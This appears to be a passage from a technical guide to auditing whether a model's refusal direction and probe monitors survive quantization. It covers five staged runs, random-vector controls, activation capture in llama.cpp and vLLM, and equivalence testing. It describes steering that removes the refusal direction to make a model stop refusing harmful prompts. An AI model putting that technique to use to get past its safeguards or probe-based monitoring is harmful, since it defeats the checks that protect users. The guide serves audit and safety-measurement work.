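| A probe along *r* works at its old threshold | Score labelled prompts with the old direction and threshold | More misses or false alarms than the auditor can accept |
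| Changing *r* changes refusals | Add *r* on harmless prompts, remove it on harmful ones, and count refusals | Little change, or as much change with an unrelated direction |

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a uniform shift in the scores can make the old threshold wrong without changing the direction. A direction can also separate the two kinds of prompt without influencing the answer, so only an intervention can establish the last claim.

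The auditor should also record how often each build refuses without steering. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics fell from 54.5% to 36.5% under NF4 before any steering. Someone who looked only at the steered scores could have blamed the steering for that loss.

Varshney accounts for different starting points by dividing each change by the largest change possible. Suppose adding *r* raises refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 81% in the original and from 10% to 82% in the copy. The increases are 76 and 72 points, out of a possible 95 and 90. Each is 80% of the maximum, so by this measure the direction works equally well in both.

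### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor chooses the layer, token position, threshold and steering strength on the original model and then keeps them fixed. The comparisons should use prompts that played no part in those choices. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values that models express, likewise uses its test set only after selecting the probe's layer.

Five runs then lead from the audit to the user's file.

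| Run | Weights | Program | Template | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit original | Audit program | Audited | Nothing |
| 2 | 16-bit, as an unquantized GGUF | llama.cpp | Audited | The software |
| 3 | The same GGUF | llama.cpp | Deployed | The format of the input |
| 4 | Q8_0 copy made by the auditor | llama.cpp | Deployed | Light rounding |
| 5 | The user's Q4_K_M file | llama.cpp | Deployed | Coarser rounding, and anything else its maker did |

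Run 1 shows whether the original result is repeatable, and is also the time to check the prompts and scoring. Varshney's pilot seemed to show a model refusing 37.5% of harmless requests. Of the 24 flagged answers, 23 were flagged because they contained "I'm sorry", in replies such as an apology that the user hadn't supplied a passage to summarise. The loading code had dropped the passages from the prompts, and after this was fixed the figure was 5%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a scoring problem of similar size. One 16-bit model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the rule for extracting its answers changed.

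Run 2 is the same-weights control, so if *r* stops working here, quantization isn't the cause. A failure that first appears in run 3 points to the template, which may have moved the token that the probe reads. A large change in run 4 would be surprising, because 8-bit rounding did little harm in most experiments. The auditor should check for a faulty conversion or a bug in the code that handles quantized weights before attributing the change to lost precision.

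Run 5 changes both the bit-width and the person who made the file. To separate their effects, the auditor can make a Q4_K_M copy from the audited checkpoint and test it between runs 4 and 5. If that copy behaves normally and the user's file doesn't, the maker's settings or edits are the likely cause.

The verdict should come from comparing run 5 with run 1, since several small changes can add up. Comparing each run with the one before it helps to find a cause. An auditor who is short of time can do runs 1 and 5 first, then the other three if the result is bad. All five runs should use the same sampling settings, preferably temperature zero without a repetition penalty. If the operator uses other settings, those need a separate run.

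### A random direction as a control

Adding any large vector to the activations can disturb a model's answers, so the auditor repeats the steering test with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. If *r* raises refusals of harmless prompts by 76 points and none of twenty random vectors raises them by more than 5, the effect is specific to *r*, or at least to directions close to it.

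Random directions are a poor control for removal because a 4,096-dimensional activation typically has only 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so removing that part does almost nothing. A stricter control is to remove the difference between the average activations of two random halves of the harmless prompts. Activations vary more along this direction than along a random one, and it has no systematic connection with harmfulness.

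Someone also has to read a sample of the steered answers. With one method of adding the direction, Varshney found that the model refused nearly all harmless prompts at one strength and none at four times that strength. The model may have stopped writing sensible text at the higher strength, but Varshney didn't measure output quality.

### How to read activations from a quantized model

llama.cpp includes an example program that prints each operation and its result while running a 4-bit GGUF. In llama.cpp's *eval-callback.cpp*, the program registers a function that runs at every step of the calculation. The printout shortens large tensors, so the auditor has to modify the function to save the whole output of layer 14 at the chosen token. llama.cpp also has an option for adding a fixed vector to a layer's output, which covers half of the steering test. Removing a direction requires custom code.

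*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) can save activations and apply steering vectors for models served in vLLM. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that runs probes inside vLLM and Transformers, with support for llama.cpp planned.

An auditor can easily save the wrong tensor. In vLLM, a Llama layer returns its MLP output and the running total from earlier steps separately, so code that saves only the first gets the MLP output instead of the full activation. To catch this mistake, Khatri runs tiny 32-bit models in both programs and requires the activations to agree within 0.1%. Saving the wrong tensor would produce an error about as large as the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for Llama and Qwen2 models, the Transformers list of layer outputs contains raw activations for every layer except the last, whose entry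 is already normalized. An auditor should rule out both mistakes in run 2 before attributing a discrepancy to quantization.

Many analysis tools can't work with 4-bit weights directly, so an auditor may expand the GGUF to 16 or 32 bits and study the expanded copy. A 32-bit copy keeps the rounding errors in the weights, which are most of what the auditor wants to examine, while expanding to 16 bits rounds the weights a second time. Neither copy reproduces llama.cpp's arithmetic, because llama.cpp usually rounds activations to 8 bits before multiplying them by 4-bit weights, and the expanded copies skip that step.

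The expanded copy is therefore useful for exploring, but the auditor should repeat the main measurements on the file itself. Running the same token IDs through both shows how much they differ. *STONIC* is stricter, taking a model's answers and activations from the same vLLM run and forbidding a second pass through Transformers. Without such a rule, the software used for measurement can easily differ from the software used in deployment. For example, *BoRP* (2026), a method for scoring answers from activations, runs on SGLang in production, but its published reference code uses Transformers.

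### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of sameness

Suppose the auditor gives 200 harmful prompts to the original and the Q4_K_M copy, without steering.

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 180 | 6 |
| Original answers | 4 | 10 |

The original refuses 186 of 200 prompts and the copy refuses 184, a difference of 1 percentage point. The difference isn't significant under McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results (p = 0.75). That alone is weak evidence that the two models behave the same, because a small enough test would find no significant difference between almost any two models. With 20 prompts, for example, a copy that lost four refusals and gained none would have a refusal rate 20 points lower, but the p-value would still be 0.125.

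Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of sameness. The auditor declares a margin in advance, computes a 90% interval for the difference, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests (TOST) at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

If *b* prompts get a refusal only from the original and *c* only from the copy, the difference among *n* prompts is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

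√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(10 − 4/200) / 200 ≈ 1.6 points.

The 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 1.58, or about −1.6 to 3.6 points. The auditor can claim that the refusal rates are equivalent within 5 points, but not within 3. The sample of 200 prompts was too small to settle the 3-point margin, so missing it doesn't show that the copy is worse. The formula is also approximate with so few disagreements.

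Two builds can differ by a statistically significant amount and still be equivalent, if the difference is within the chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' performance on Korean and English puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models performed significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points.

The verdict of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found five of ten pairs of models equivalent within 0.02 units of loss, and all ten within 0.03. It also tested a design that was expected to differ, for which the interval ran from −0.041 to −0.025. That design fails at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the widest margin in the study. An auditor can likewise run a badly damaged build, such as a 2-bit copy that has lost many refusals, through the same test. If the damaged build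 passes, the margin is too wide or the prompts are too easy.

For refusals, the margin should reflect how many extra harmful answers the user could accept. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it distinguished differed by 30 to 48, and it also reported results at 3 and 7. Probe measurements need margins in their own units. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used a margin of 0.03 in correlation, twice its tolerance for differences among its best three layers. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none stated a margin in advance.

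### How many prompts does the test need?

The number depends on how often the two builds disagree. If they disagree on a share *p* of prompts and their true refusal rates are equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin *m* requires about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*/*m*² ≈ 8.56 *p*/*m*².

| Margin | 5% of verdicts differ | 10% of verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 170 prompts | 340 prompts |
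| 3 points | 480 | 950 |
| 2 points | 1,070 | 2,140 |

Singh's published tables give smaller sample sizes because they use 0.842 in place of 1.282. With 0.842, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success, but the chance that both succeed, as they must, is only 60%. The test also needs more prompts if the true refusal rates differ. If the copy's true rate is 1 point lower, showing equivalence within 3 points takes about 770 prompts at the 5% disagreement rate.

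A harder test can need fewer questions. In Singh's data, compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 14% of questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on 4.8% in the harder GPQA, so MMLU needs almost three times as many questions for the same margin.

Finding a large loss is easier than proving a close match. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and separate prompts for each build, the auditor needs

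*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196,

or about 200 prompts per build. Giving both builds the same prompts reduces this. If the copy loses 12% of refusals and gains 2%, about 110 prompts are enough.

The saving depends on knowing which results belong to the same prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results for each condition but not the links between them, so its main comparison had to use three run-level averages. The prompts must also be independent, because 200 paraphrases of 20 requests contain far less information than 200 different requests.

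Bhandari and Wade's steering study gives an idea of how much testing this can take. They used about 200 mathematics questions per measurement and five repeats per model, with a margin of 3 points. Every single-model result was inconclusive, and only the INT8 results pooled over three models met the margin.

### Can one quantized build stand for others?

A test of one file applies to every copy with the same hash if the program, template and settings match too. It also applies to a file with identical tensors and different metadata, once the auditor has compared the token IDs.

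A shared label is much weaker grounds for assuming that a finding holds on another build. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ copies of four models, changing only the random sample of calibration text between copies. The five GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B differed by up to 6.4 points on MMLU. Whether GPTQ or AWQ scored better depended on the sample in five of the eight model-benchmark pairs. Those copies weren't GGUF files, and a Q4_K_M file made without an importance matrix uses no calibration text. But if two makers used different importance matrices, the auditor has good reason to test both files.

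Results for one quantization recipe may not apply to the next more precise one. Kurt's Q4_K_M and Q5_0 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.4% and 79.1% on school mathematics when the scorer accepted answers in any format, but 14.5% and 37.7% when it required one format. A pass at 4 bits makes a serious problem at 5 bits less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the two copies have different rounding errors, and Kaya found that the pattern of errors matters as well as their size.

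An auditor who wants to make a claim about Q4_K_M copies in general has to test several from different makers and report the range. Singh found that averages over five calibration samples were usually more stable than single copies, but warned against treating five as enough.

### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Another download with the same hashes | Nothing for the weights; check the server's token IDs |
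| Template, system prompt or reasoning setting | Compare token IDs, then repeat all tests on the prompts that changed |
| Program version, hardware or cache format | Run fixed token IDs again; repeat the other tests if activations differ more than before |
| New GGUF under the same name | Compare the tensors; if any differ, repeat run 5 |
| New adapter or merge | Estimate the direction again, reset the threshold and repeat all tests |
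| New official checkpoint | Start again from run 1 |
| New language or kind of user | Repeat the probe and steering tests on suitable prompts |

The last row is easy to forget because no file changes. Khatri warns that a probe's accuracy applies only to data like its test data, and can decline when the subject matter changes, as well as when the checkpoint or template does. Running 20 or 30 fixed prompts after every restart is a quick routine check. That is far too few prompts to show equivalence, but enough to catch a missing template or the wrong file.

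### What should the auditor publish?

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) reports tests of 15 open models as controllers for web servers and includes a table of the files used. One row lists the repository `unsloth/Qwen3-4B-GGUF`, the format BF16, the commit `22c9fc8` and the download date, 8 June 2025. These details are enough to find the right version of the repository, even if `main` has since changed.

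The table omits the file names and hashes, the original checkpoint behind each GGUF, the llama.cpp version, and the chat template the server used. The commit pins the template inside the GGUF, but the server may have used a different one, which matters because this study switched reasoning on and off through the template. The table also shortens the commit hashes to seven characters, so a reader has to look up the full ones.

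Makarov published a similar table of model revisions that also gives revisions for the toxicity classifiers, training comments and test prompts. A change in any of these could alter the result as much as a change in the build.

A record for the refusal example could fit on one page.

| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which of the three claims the auditor tested, the margin, and the date of choosing it |
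| Audited checkpoint | Repository, full commit and a link to the signed manifest |
| Deployed build | Repository, full commit, file name, SHA-256, recipe, source checkpoint and importance matrix |
| Input | Hashes of the template and tokenizer files, system prompt, reasoning setting, date and token IDs |
| Software | Program and version, hardware, cache format and sampling settings |
| Measurement | The vector *r*, its layer, tensor and token position, the threshold and the steering strength |
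| Prompts and scoring | Dataset revisions, the judge's version and its agreement with human labels |
| Results | Outcomes of all five runs and the controls, linked by prompt |
| Verdict | "186 and 184 refusals out of 200; 10 verdicts differ; equivalent within 5 points, not within 3" |
| Expiry | The changes that require a new test |

The linked outcomes are the most useful part for readers who disagree with the auditor's margin, because they can use them to repeat the calculation with a different one. Singh estimates that a file of these outcomes for a few thousand test items would be a few megabytes. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks.
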